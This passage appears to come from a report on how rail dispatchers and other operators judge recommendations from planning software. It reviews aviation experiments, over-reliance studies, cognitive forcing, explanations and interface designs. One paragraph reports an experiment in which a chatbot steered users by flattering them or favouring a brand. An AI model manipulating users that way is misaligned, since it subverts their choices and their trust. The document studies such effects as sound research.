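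Now suppose the dispatcher sees the recommendation first and accepts it in half of the cases where she would have disagreed. Both are then wrong in 6 conflicts and right in 81, so the chance of error when they agree rises to 6 in 87, or 6.9 per cent. She would have caught 8 of the software's 10 errors but now catches only 4. But her own errors fall from 20 to 15, because the software is right more often than she is. An experiment that measured only her accuracy would show an improvement, although she had become a worse check on the software.

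### Thirty pilots and four storms

The experiment closest to rescheduling comes from aviation. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots to reroute an aircraft already flying towards bad weather, a job pilots share with air traffic controllers and airline dispatchers. The pilots came from eight major airlines and had flown an average of 9,300 hours as commercial pilots.

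The planning software showed the current weather and a one-hour forecast on a map, and it calculated the time and fuel for up to four routes. The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions:

- **Sketching.** The pilot drew a route by clicking on one navigation point after another. The software filled in details such as altitudes, fuel and arrival times, but never proposed a route.
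- **Suggestions on request.** The pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them.
- **Automatic suggestions.** The software proposed a route free of forecast turbulence and rain as soon as the case began. The pilot could still request other routes or sketch them.

Every pilot practised for about an hour and a half, then worked through the same four cases in the same order while thinking aloud.

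In the first case, a line of thunderstorms blocked the way from Portland towards Chicago, and all 30 pilots flew around it to the north. With each of the two versions that could suggest routes, nine of the ten pilots took the computer's route, which passed fairly close to the storm. Only two of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes chose that one, and six stayed farther from the storm. The difference was statistically significant.

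The pilots' comments suggest why. Those who sketched had to choose one leg at a time, and at one navigation point they had to decide whether to turn towards the destination or continue north of the storm. They zoomed in, saw how close the shorter leg came to the forecast storm, and began to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the others looked at the complete route on a map of the whole country, where it seemed fine. The suggestion did no harm because all the northern routes were reasonable, but it removed the step that had led the sketching pilots to question the forecast.

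In the second case, suggestions helped. The storm looked smaller on its southern side, but aircraft flying south of it met headwinds. Four of the ten pilots who sketched went south, which took about 8 minutes longer and used 3 per cent more fuel. Three of the sketching pilots had never opened the wind display. Of the 20 pilots who could get suggestions, 19 went north.

The third case was the one where the computer's suggestion was poor. Thunderstorms were scattered between Cheyenne and San Antonio, some too high to fly over. The software treated the forecast as certain. With its default limits, it proposed an eastern route between two severe storms that could easily have merged. If a pilot allowed light turbulence and rain, it proposed a better route to the west.

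| Version | Chose the poor eastern route | Worked out routes in more than one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Suggestions on request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic suggestions | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

A NASA report on the experiment, Smith, McCoy and colleagues' *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, puts the result more dramatically, stating that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor change of route, but the counts were only four pilots and one. If the version of the software made no difference, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 30 per cent of the time. The first case is much stronger evidence that suggestions influence pilots, and the third shows how this influence could do harm.

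The fourth case involved a single storm near Dallas with only a few sensible ways round it, and the version pilots used made little difference. Seven pilots with automatic suggestions took the suggested northern route, as did five in each of the other groups. Ten of the 30 pilots accepted 3 more minutes of flying to pass south of the storm, which was drifting north-east. Layton and colleagues do not treat either choice as an error, since pilots can reasonably disagree about how much fuel a wider margin is worth.

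### How a poor suggestion survived inspection

It would be easy to conclude that the four pilots with automatic suggestions simply stopped thinking. But nine of the ten pilots in that group worked out routes in more than one direction, so at least three of the four who accepted the poor route had looked at an alternative in detail. (They had a head start on this measure, because the computer had already given them a route in one direction.)

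Several pilots in this group reached the eastern route in a similar way. After seeing the computer's suggestion of that route, they came up with a western one for comparison. They rejected the western route only because the turbulence display showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes on its last third. Having no other plan in mind, they went back to the computer's suggestion without considering what would happen if the storms on either side of the eastern route grew. One of them said afterwards that he would prefer the western route.

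By the definition above, these pilots' judgement was independent about the western route but hardly independent about the eastern one. A train dispatcher could make the same mistake. She sees the recommendation to send the express first, tries holding the express instead, notices that it would miss its slot at the next junction, and accepts the recommendation. She has considered an alternative but hasn't looked for faults in the recommended plan, so she doesn't think of the bus.

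Layton and colleagues regard over-reliance as too shallow an explanation for this behaviour because it does not help a designer decide what to change. A warning to be more critical might have made these pilots examine the western route even harder. The word still fits the outcome, because the pilots had the weather data on screen and the expertise to interpret it.

Pilots who planned by hand could also choose poor routes. The one sketching pilot who chose the eastern route found it himself by repeatedly picking whichever next point lay farther from the nearest storm. Another pilot went all the way round the storms to the east, using 24 per cent more fuel than a reasonable western route needed.

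Good choices are also limited evidence of judgement. Seven of the ten pilots who could request suggestions avoided the poor route, but only three of the ten had worked out routes in more than one direction, so at least four of the seven chose well without a detailed comparison. The software proposed the western route to anyone who allowed light turbulence and rain, so some of these pilots may have avoided the poor route because of the limits they happened to enter.

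The pilots with automatic suggestions still kept some independence. Nine of ten accepted the reasonable suggestion in the first case, but only four of ten accepted the poor one in the third, so the weather affected their decisions. The two good suggestions they had already received may have made them less critical, and real operators will usually have received far more than two before a bad one.

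In February 2026, two academics at Wharton business school coined the term "cognitive surrender" for something more extreme. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column in The Straits Times, quotes their description of a person who "relinquishes cognitive control and adopts the AI's judgment as their own". The dispatcher who never thinks about the bus comes close to this. Most of the pilots who accepted the eastern route do not, because they looked at the weather, compared routes and gave reasons, so a control room that watched only for surrender would miss cases like theirs.

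### The repeat with airline dispatchers

Airline dispatchers plan and follow flights from the ground, so their work resembles a train dispatcher's more closely than a pilot's does. Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993), in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, ran the same experiment with 27 of them. Smith (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, considers both the dispatchers and the 30 pilots. He concludes that a recommendation that appears early in people's own evaluation of a problem can significantly affect how they assess the situation and compare solutions. A poor recommendation can strongly influence them to make a poor decision.

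An effect on how people assess the situation is more worrying than an effect on which plan they choose. An operator could correct a biased choice by comparing the plans again, but if the recommendation has also distorted her view of the storm or the blocked line, she will repeat the comparison with the same mistaken view.

The same recommendation might plausibly do less harm if it came later, as the word "early" suggests, but the experiment did not test this directly. No version showed a suggestion only after the participant had drawn a route. In the closest comparison, pilots who received suggestions automatically and those who had to ask chose the poor route about equally often (four and three of ten).

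Automation seems to have had a similar effect on a simpler decision. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a study in which 25 per cent of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75 per cent of crews whose equipment sensed conditions automatically. The magazine presents this as a new type of error that computerised aids may create.

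### How much evidence people ask for

A recommendation may also change how much evidence people want before they say yes. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested this online with 290 people in the United Kingdom. Each puzzle showed 16 words, and participants judged whether a given theme was present. Some words were misleading, so a theme could seem present when it was not. Participants solved ten puzzles with feedback and ten without.

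The simulated AI used answers that GPT-4 had generated in advance, 70 per cent of which were right. One group had no AI. Three groups received a yes-or-no recommendation, either alone, with an explanation and signs of uncertainty, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group had the exploration tools but no recommendation.

Benk and Miller used the criterion from signal detection theory, but their signal is the theme in the puzzle, not a flawed recommendation. Their criterion therefore measures how much evidence people need before they say a theme is present. It was 1.16 for people without AI and differed in the other groups.

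| Support | Difference in threshold |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with exploration tools | −0.21 |
| Exploration tools without recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

All three kinds of recommendation significantly lowered the threshold. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or in sensitivity, the ability to tell puzzles with the theme from those without it. People with exploration tools and no recommendation averaged 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people with only a recommendation.

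The lower threshold, which Benk and Miller call a hidden bias, is not plainly worse, because a threshold of 1.16 is already strict. Suppose there are 100 puzzles with the theme and 100 without, and sensitivity is 1 (an invented figure). At a threshold of 1.16, people find the theme in about 25 puzzles and wrongly report it in about 5. At 0.82, the threshold with recommendations and explanations, they find it in about 37 and wrongly report it in about 9. Total errors fall from roughly 80 to 72. The lower threshold is then worse only if a false report is more than about 2.6 times as harmful as a missed theme. That could easily be true in a criminal investigation, which is Benk and Miller's comparison, but the puzzle results are not evidence of it.

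People's threshold may also have appeared lower because they sometimes copied the AI. Participants without AI rarely marked a theme as present. If the AI did so more often, anyone who sometimes copied it would seem to need less evidence, even if their own standard had not changed.

The experiment found no significant change in the threshold when operators had exploration tools without a recommendation, but this does not show that the threshold stayed the same. The estimate of −0.09 has a margin of error of about 0.12 in either direction, so the true effect could be as large as the −0.19 for a plain recommendation.

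Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices. Greater knowledge improved participants' sensitivity without affecting their threshold. But the experts were lay people who knew more about this kind of puzzle, so the finding is weak evidence about a dispatcher with twenty years on the same line.

The result for the group with both a recommendation and exploration tools is more useful for control rooms. Their threshold was about as low as that of people who had only the recommendation. The pilots with automatic suggestions also explored alternatives, yet four of the ten accepted the poor route. If ADA-PMB showed a panel of alternatives below its recommendation, dispatchers might use the panel heavily and still lean towards the recommendation.

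### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes people think before they can accept advice. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where people use checklists or must name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They tested several versions, including making people answer before seeing the advice, making them wait for it, and showing it only on request. With these steps, people followed wrong advice less often than when they immediately saw a recommendation with an explanation.

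These steps would work differently in a control room. If a dispatcher had to answer first, she would mark which train she would hold before seeing the software's plan. She could then compare the plan with her own answer, and if they differed, she would know to find out why. With a delay, she would see the conflict immediately and the recommendation some seconds later, but she might not use the time to think. If the software gave advice only on request, she could solve easy conflicts alone, but when busy she might ask every time.

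Later trials have given mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 373 participants in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. This failure matters because such judgements, like an operator's decisions, involve incomplete evidence, uncertain outcomes and potentially serious mistakes. In many other trials, participants answer short questions with a known solution.

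Another design gives people only part of the AI's solution and leaves them to work out the rest. In a trial that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, people relied less on wrong answers when they saw a partial solution than when they saw no explanation, but a complete solution reduced that reliance further. People may find it easier to spot an error in a plan they can see in full. A partial rescheduling plan would be particularly awkward, since the problem is often how one train's delay affects the next. Phrasing the advice as a question seems more promising. In another trial that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, people judged information better when the AI presented its assessment as a question than when it explained its reasons.

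In an experiment, Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared a simple warning with one that required a written response. Their 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to steer them, for instance by flattering them or favouring a brand. Participants who received no warning followed 71.7 per cent of the steered recommendations. A simple warning at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7 per cent. When participants also had to respond to the warning in writing, the figure was 63.0 per cent, which did not differ significantly from either of the other two.

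The extra work therefore brought no clear benefit and may have weakened the warning. The simple warning changed what participants did without making them more aware of being steered. In every group, at least half of the participants flagged none of the manipulative messages. Rescheduling software, unlike the chatbot in the experiment, does not try to manipulate people, but an operator's own account of whether it influenced her is probably unreliable too.

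### Questioning the assumptions of a plan

Most trials of cognitive forcing concern a single answer, but rescheduling software produces a plan. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing on the execution plans that AI systems now often present before or alongside their work. A language model received a writing task, such as analysing a set of product reviews, and produced a list of steps and a draft. The study had 214 participants in four groups. Before judging the draft, one group had to answer short questions about which assumptions the plan relied on, and another about how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group answered both sets of questions, and the fourth answered none.

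The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most and did not increase mental effort. Ghosh and colleagues say that combining the two sets may be ineffective or even harmful. Participants thought the questions about changed steps were more helpful, although these worked less well. A railway that chose between the sets based on its dispatchers' preferences could easily choose the less effective one.

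Summarising product reviews is very different from dispatching trains, and nobody has yet shown that the result carries over. But the explanation fits the pilots' mistake well. The eastern route was good only if the storms stayed where they were forecast to be. Asking a pilot to name the assumption behind that route would have made him think about the forecast, whereas asking about a different route would have turned his attention back to the western one, which he had already rejected.

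For the two trains, the equivalent question is "What must be true for sending the express first to be the better plan?" One answer is that delaying the regional train by 5 minutes does no more harm than delaying the express by 5 minutes. A dispatcher who states that assumption has a good chance of remembering the bus. But after a hundred such questions, she may start typing the same answer every time.

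### Evidence for several options and no recommendation

Evaluative support gives evidence for and against several options and recommends none. Tim Miller proposed it in his 2023 paper *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* As he and Benk restate the argument, anyone who receives a recommendation must decide both which option is best and whether to trust the advice. These questions are easy to confuse, and a dispatcher may feel that she is thinking about a junction when she is thinking about whether ADA-PMB is usually right about it.

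In the two-train case, an evaluative display would show both orders side by side. It would list the delays and other effects of each order, such as a blocked platform or a missed slot. It would mark neither as the better one, so the dispatcher would have no default plan to accept.

Layton and colleagues suggested something similar almost thirty years earlier. They wanted the computer to find the best route on each side of the storm and leave the choice to the pilot. This would keep the main benefit of automatic planning. In the second case, pilots who sketched went south partly because they had not noticed the headwinds, but a display with the best northern and southern routes side by side would have shown the extra time and fuel. In the third case, pilots would have seen a western route from the start, presented as equal to the eastern one.

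They also warned that people may fix on the options in front of them and fail to notice that a better one is missing or that all of them are poor. This danger is greater in rescheduling because there are so many possible plans, and the software has to select two or three to show. If it selects them by total delay, they may all be versions of the same idea. Grouping plans by what the dispatcher would do, such as holding the express, holding the regional train or sending one by another track, would give her a real choice.

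The software also supplies the evidence on each side, so if it has no data on the bus, the bus will not appear under either option. An evaluative display can't then remind the dispatcher of the bus, but it gives her a better chance of thinking of it herself, because she has to decide how much each delay matters.

If the software is better than the operator at resolving a particular kind of conflict and both have the same information, withholding its recommendation will sometimes lead her to choose a worse option. The case for evaluative support, which presents evidence without a recommendation, is therefore strongest where operators know things that the software does not. There is still little direct evidence for this approach. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who explored evidence without a recommendation were no more accurate than the other participants.

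### What the extra thinking costs

Added time is the easiest drawback to measure. In Benk and Miller's puzzles, exploring evidence took about 20 seconds longer than judging a recommendation. Suppose a forcing step also adds 20 seconds to each of a dispatcher's decisions, 10 per cent of recommendations are flawed, and the step raises the share of flawed ones she catches by 20 percentage points. Over 50 recommendations, the step would prevent one error (50 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 1) and add about 17 minutes to her work.

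Spending seventeen minutes to prevent one error is worthwhile if the error would strand a trainload of people overnight, but not if it would delay a freight train by a minute. The time needed depends heavily on how good the software is. If only one recommendation in a thousand is flawed, the same step takes nearly 28 hours for each error it prevents. A railway that introduces forcing with a new system should therefore expect to reconsider it as the system improves.

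Operators who are annoyed by forcing steps can bypass most of them. A dispatcher who has to enter an answer first, for example, can click on either train without looking. Buçinca and colleagues found that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so staff may most want to bypass the most effective steps. Warnings also become less effective when repeated, although varying their appearance can slow the decline.

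Forcing also tends to help people more if they enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Buçinca and colleagues found that people high in this trait benefited more, and the steps in the psychiatric trial failed particularly among people low in it. The operators who most need a push to check the software may therefore gain least from forcing. Nobody seems to have measured whether experienced dispatchers, whose job is largely solving problems, differ from the general public in need for cognition.

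A forcing step can also make decisions worse, because an operator who has committed to an answer may defend it against good advice. A trial that counts only how often people accept wrong advice would not reveal this, because a step that made them reject more advice, both good and bad, would look like a success.

### An operator with two minutes

Suppose a dispatcher has two minutes before the express passes the last place where it could wait. Telephoning the signal setter takes 40 seconds, so she has 80 seconds to decide.

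She has no time to work out a complete plan before seeing the software's. Airline dispatchers have more time, but even a single route can take them too long. Popular Science's *Alaska Airlines is using artificial intelligence to craft flight plans* quotes a manager at the airline who says a person would need 30 or 40 minutes to devise some of the routes its software finds. If dispatchers had to devise a route themselves before seeing the software's, the airline would lose most of the software's benefit.

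But the dispatcher can say in a few seconds which train she would hold. She would then be choosing the direction of a solution and leaving the details to the software, much as a pilot might decide to pass north of a storm before looking at routes. This might take no extra time, because ADA-PMB's solver has up to 60 seconds to find a plan, and a system that displayed the conflict while the solver was running could collect her answer in the meantime. A further delay after the plan was ready would only use up time she needs for the telephone call.

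Giving advice only on request saves time when the operator already knows what to do, but it does not seem to protect her judgement much once she asks. Pilots who requested suggestions accepted the computer's route in the first case exactly as often as pilots who received it automatically.

Once the solver has finished, seeing the best plan for each order of the trains side by side probably suits the operator better than a single recommendation. She has two plans to compare and can read the main consequences of each in well under 80 seconds. When the stakes are high, the interface could then show her a short question about what the better-looking plan assumes. This combination has not been tested in a control room, and Ghosh and colleagues' results are a reason to test the question separately, in case the comparison and the question work less well together than one of them alone.

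If an operator faces six conflicts in two minutes, an extra 20 seconds on each would use up all her time. A recommendation she can accept quickly is then the better design for the minor conflicts, even though she will sometimes accept a bad one, because she needs to save her attention for the conflicts where her own knowledge is most likely to matter.

Those conflicts are hard to identify. If the software picks them by expected delay, it will class the conflict between the two trains as minor, because the two orders differ by only 3 minutes. Simple rules would help, such as always showing both options for the last trains of the evening or for places where dispatchers have often overridden the software. The dispatcher also needs a quick way to open both options for any other conflict, since she may be the only one who has heard about a delayed school party or a broken lift.

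## What operators need to understand about the system's plan

A dispatcher who sees both possible orders for two trains side by side can compare the resulting delays, but she may not know what the software left out of the comparison. How well she can check a plan depends on which parts of the software's work she understands.

### Four kinds of understanding

An operator may understand the state of the network, the plan and its consequences, why the software chose that plan, and when the software is unreliable. The example of the late express and the punctual regional train shows what each of these adds. The software recommends sending the express first, which delays the regional train by 5 minutes and makes its passengers miss the last bus.

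| What the dispatcher understands | What she knows | What she can conclude about the bus |
|---|---|---|
| State of the network | Where both trains are, how late the express is, which tracks are free | Nothing |
| Plan and consequences | The express goes first and the regional train arrives 5 minutes late | Passengers will miss it, if she happens to know when it leaves |
| Reasons | The software minimises total delay, using train positions, running times and track layout | The software ignored it |
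| Unreliable situations | Recommendations for the last trains of the evening are often poor | Something may be wrong, but not what |

A dispatcher who knows the bus timetable can work out from the 5-minute delay that passengers will be stranded. But she may assume that the plan already accounts for the missed bus as well as the delay to the express. She can learn otherwise only from the plan's objective and the list of facts behind it. These may also remind a dispatcher who has forgotten the bus, by showing that the software has no data on onward connections.

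Designers cannot list everything a program leaves out, but they could name the few omissions that matter most often, such as connections, school parties and broken lifts. Dispatchers who have overridden the software could help identify them.

Even the people who build a system may not know where it is unreliable. Rail Engineer, a trade magazine, describes an investigation by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch into a level crossing near Witham station. After drivers complained that signals cleared late, the railway used a "non-stopping" setting for trains that were due to stop at the station. Signallers did not know how this affected the crossing's warning time. The designer of the route-setting system had also added a rule to delay the crossing, without realising that the interlocking already did so.

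Operators do not need all of this information at once. Mussi and colleagues distinguish explanations of why a system acted from displays of what is happening now. Operators can learn in advance how a process works, but have to keep updating their picture of the current situation. A dispatcher could therefore learn in training that the software minimises total delay and has no bus data. During a shift, she would mainly need to see the trains, the plan and anything unusual about the current conflict.

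### Signallers and the automation they work with

*Understanding is key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018) reports a field study of signallers' understanding of Automatic Route Setting (ARS). ARS does not show which route it will set next, so signallers have to predict this from experience and step in beforehand if they disagree.

The researchers watched 21 signallers at eight workstations in four signalling centres. All had at least five years' experience with ARS. In each of 24 90-minute sessions, an observer recorded every five seconds whether the signaller was monitoring, intervening, planning, communicating or doing something unrelated to signalling, which the researchers call quiet time. The signallers also rated 19 statements about ARS, such as "I understand how ARS works".

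Operators worked in very different ways, even at the same workstation and time of day. Monitoring took up 48 per cent of their time on average, but ranged from 16 to 73 per cent in individual sessions. Interventions took between 1 and 19 per cent, and quiet time between 4 and 66 per cent.

Signallers who intervened least were more likely than those who intervened most to say they understood how ARS works and why it makes its decisions. They also trusted it more. The two groups differed on only one of six statements about reliability and competence. Balfe and colleagues conclude that understanding may matter more than reliability in real control rooms, although laboratory experiments have usually found the opposite.

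Reliability may still matter. The signallers all agreed that ARS performs well in normal running and strongly disagreed that it performs well during disruption. Because these ratings varied so little between signallers, they could hardly explain why some intervened more than others.

The study is also small, with about 13 signallers in each comparison. The researchers tested 19 statements against three activities, and about three of those 57 comparisons would come out significant by chance. They found nine significant results, so chance probably does not explain them all. But signallers rated their own understanding, and nobody tested whether those who claimed to understand ARS could predict its next route.

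Feeling that they understand a system may also make operators complacent. Signallers with the most quiet time were more likely to say that ARS is easy to understand, and more likely to have confidence in its decisions when they were uncertain about them. That confidence is risky unless they actually know when ARS is dependable.

### Explanations that persuade

Many designers put an explanation next to the recommendation, hoping that operators will notice when the reasoning is poor. One large experiment tested this idea on tasks other than rescheduling. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools.

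The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that neither always following the AI nor always ignoring it would give the best results. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted text in the reviews or a short written argument for an LSAT answer.

On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence were right 89 per cent of the time, and those who also saw the AI's explanation of its recommendation were right 88 per cent of the time. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks.

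On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explanations of the recommended answer improved accuracy when the AI was right but reduced it when the AI was wrong, a difference the averages obscure. On book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people could easily see the AI's mistakes on books, so participants may have learned to rely on it less.

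The LSAT result is more worrying for rescheduling because the explanations in that study were arguments. One of the researchers wrote them, including an argument for each wrong answer. An articulate argument for sending the express first could persuade a dispatcher in the same way, even if every statement in it were true.

Few participants seem to have used the explanations to check the AI's reasoning. In a sample of their own accounts, 42 per cent mentioned using the explanations, but only 5 per cent mentioned using them for this purpose. Some used the highlighted words to skim the review instead of reading it. In a pilot, highlighting the evidence for both answers weakened the tendency to accept wrong advice, which is consistent with the case for evaluative support. In the main experiment, however, it did not significantly improve accuracy.

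### When checking is cheaper than solving

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that explanations may have failed in such experiments because they saved people little work. Someone with a recommendation can solve the problem alone, check the recommendation, or accept it with almost no effort. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as solving the problem, the explanation gives people no new reason to check.

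One way to write this uses *p* for the chance that the recommendation is wrong and *G* for the gain from correcting it, as before. Let *s* be the chance that a check reveals an error, and *C* the cost of checking. A check is worthwhile if

*p* × *s* × *G* > *C*,

and if it also costs less than solving the problem from scratch.

Suppose 10 per cent of recommendations are wrong, a check reveals half of the errors, and correcting one is worth ten minutes of a dispatcher's time. It is then worth spending up to 30 seconds on a check (0.10 × 0.5 × 600). A written explanation that takes 45 seconds to read would not be worth her time, but a diagram that takes 10 seconds would. If the diagram helped her notice 80 per cent of errors instead of half, it would be worth spending up to 48 seconds on it.

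Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the argument in five online studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. The researchers counted accepting any wrong recommendation as over-reliance.

| What the researchers varied | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the maze, with or without the AI's path highlighted | 340 | Highlighting reduced over-reliance, but only in the largest mazes |
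| Highlighted path or written directions ("left, up, right") | 340, half of them from the first study | More over-reliance with written directions in medium and large mazes |
| How obvious the AI's error was | 286, including 31 new participants | No over-reliance among the 15 people who saw the wrong part of the path in blue |
| Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer | 114 | Less over-reliance with the larger bonus |
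| How much people valued the explanation | 76 | They valued it more when the maze was harder or the explanation easier to read |

In a maze task, people given written directions over-relied on the AI about as much as people given no explanation. A highlighted path contained the same information, but people could compare it with the maze at a glance. An explanation therefore has to contain the right information and make the AI's answer easier to check.

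The studies support the cost-benefit argument well, but the maze explanations had an unusual advantage. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who followed the path carefully would find the error. A dispatcher can find an error the same way on a time-distance graph if the plan makes two trains meet on single track. But the plan that strands the bus passengers breaks no rule, and the graph would show no such conflict. Drawing the plan clearly would make it easier to check and might make the dispatcher more confident in it, unless the display also showed the missing connections.

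### Explanations written by language models

Rescheduling software could use a language model to explain its plan. The evidence on such explanations comes from other tasks and is mixed. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites an experiment by Kim and others in which language-model explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on incorrect answers.

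*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a much better result on LSAT questions.

| What people saw | Agreed with correct advice | Recovered from wrong advice | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Recommendation with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Recommendation with expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
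| Recommendation with language-model explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

These figures imply that the AI was right on 60 per cent of the questions. People who saw only its recommendation therefore did worse than the AI alone, while those with language-model explanations did better by 12.5 percentage points. Merely persuasive explanations would have led people to recover from fewer of the AI's wrong answers, but they recovered from more. They still failed to recover from over half of them.

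This result differs from the LSAT result of Bansal and colleagues, but it is hard to say why because the two experiments used different AI systems and explanations. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes measuring error verifiability, which is how well a justification helps people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. This is more useful than asking whether explanations work in general. The paper also cites Fok and Weld's argument that people and AI together rarely outperform either alone with the help of explanations, because explanations don't enable people to verify the answer.

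The explanation "the express should go first to stabilise traffic on the corridor" sounds professional, but a dispatcher cannot check it. A better one is "Express first: 5 minutes of delay. Regional train first: 8 minutes. Connections not included." She can check both delays against the graph, and she knows that she has to account for connections herself.

A helpful explanation may not give the system's actual reasons. In the LSAT experiment by Bansal and colleagues, a researcher who had no part in producing the AI's answers wrote the arguments for them, so the arguments could not describe how the AI had reached those answers. Such an experiment can measure whether explanations help people decide, but not whether they reflect the system's actual reasoning. Similarly, a language model that is given only the finished plan can write a sensible justification for it even if the solver chose the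 plan for other reasons.

Engineers can test a stated reason for an optimiser's plan by changing the factor it cites and running the program again. Suppose the language model writes that the express goes first because it is a long-distance train. The engineers relabel it as a regional train, keep its speed and priority weight, and get the same plan, so the train's category was not the reason. Waiting would delay the express by 8 minutes and the other train by 5. When the engineers reduce the express's delay to 4 minutes, the order reverses, which shows that the plan depended on the comparison of delays.

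Engineers could run many such tests before introducing the system. A simpler precaution is to take the reasons directly from the solver's numbers and use the language model only to phrase them.

### Showing the space of workable actions

Ecological interface design shows operators the limits that any plan has to respect, so they can see which actions are possible, whereas an explanation usually covers one plan. Mussi and colleagues recommend this approach for control rooms. It comes from cognitive engineering and is called "ecological" because it starts from the environment in which the work takes place.

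Designers first analyse the constraints of that environment. Some are physical, such as how fast a train can brake, and others come from people's aims and rules, such as priorities and safety distances. This analysis is the same whether a person or a machine will act. The designers then draw the constraints so that operators can see which actions remain possible. Finally, they show the machine's plan among those actions so that operators can compare it with the alternatives.

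For the two trains, let *e* be the number of minutes for which the dispatcher delays the express, and *r* the number for which she delays the regional train. If the express goes first, the regional train must wait 5 minutes plus any time the express has lost. If the regional train goes first, the express must wait 8 minutes plus any time the regional train has lost. A plan therefore avoids the conflict if

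*r* ≥ *e* + 5 or *e* ≥ *r* + 8.

Suppose also that the express loses its slot at the next junction if it waits more than 12 minutes. A display could put *e* on one axis and *r* on the other, shade the combinations that fail, and mark the software's plan at *e* = 0, *r* = 5. That point lies on the edge of the workable area, so if the express loses one more minute, the regional train has to wait 6. Holding the express for 10 minutes causes more delay, but that plan still works if the regional train runs up to 2 minutes late.

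If the dispatcher remembers the bus, she knows that *r* must be below 4. She can then see at once from the drawing, without reading any justification of the software's choice, that every otherwise workable plan with the express in front fails. She can also see that she has to hold the express for between 8 and 12 minutes to save the connection. But if she has forgotten the bus, nothing in the drawing reminds her of it.

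The same idea works in air traffic control, where displays of this kind go by the name of solution space diagrams. Suppose two aircraft at the same altitude must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart. If they are *d* miles apart and fly straight, they will come too close if one moves, relative to the other, within an angle of

arcsin(5 / *d*)

on either side of the direct line between them. At 40 miles the angle is about 7 degrees, at 20 miles about 14 and at 10 miles 30. A display can translate this into the headings and speeds that a controller must avoid, and shade them. The controller can then see her options shrink as the aircraft approach each other, and whether a recommended turn barely avoids the shaded area or leaves a wide margin.

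Mussi and colleagues argue for the approach on principle, not from trial results. The air traffic experiment by Griffiths and colleagues offers some indirect support, because students handled missed conflicts faster when the software had only been highlighting possible conflicts. But the highlighting left out most of what an ecological display would show, and the experiment compared amounts of automation, not ways of presenting a plan.

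Rescheduling displays are also hard to scale up, because a drawing that needs two axes for two trains would need at least twenty for twenty trains, and nobody could read it. Designers would have to show one conflict at a time, or shade the parts of a time-distance graph where a train's line could move. Mussi and colleagues suggest combining ecological design with the Joint Control Framework, a method for describing which activities people and machines do and when. Ecological design helps designers decide what the display should contain, and the framework helps them decide when the operator needs to see it.

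### Visual tools for train conflicts

*Visual Analytics for Supporting Conflict Resolution in Large Railway Networks*, by Schlegel, Jentner and colleagues, presents a prototype that lets dispatchers see the reasons for a recommendation as well as its effects. They developed it with RFI, which manages Italy's railway tracks. RFI's existing rule-based system proposes which of two trains should go first, but most operators ignore it because it gives no explanation. They rely on experience instead, which often works because the same two trains tend to conflict at the same time every day.

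The prototype shows the two possible schedules side by side, with the changes shaded in red, and compares their predicted costs. A decision tree shows how the system chose its prediction model, based on factors such as the section of line, the time of day and the type of train. Another view lists earlier conflicts of the same kind, with the system's recommendation and the operator's decision for each. This could help somebody new to the area, although a long record of similar decisions may only reflect habit.

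Schlegel and colleagues want operators to judge whether the model covers everything they consider important. In their example, one model uses weather, past delays, stopping times, running times and congestion. A dispatcher who saw that list could notice that onward connections are missing. But to save time, the prototype displays only the three factors that most influence the model. If connections aren't among the three, she can't tell whether the model gives them little weight or has no data on them.

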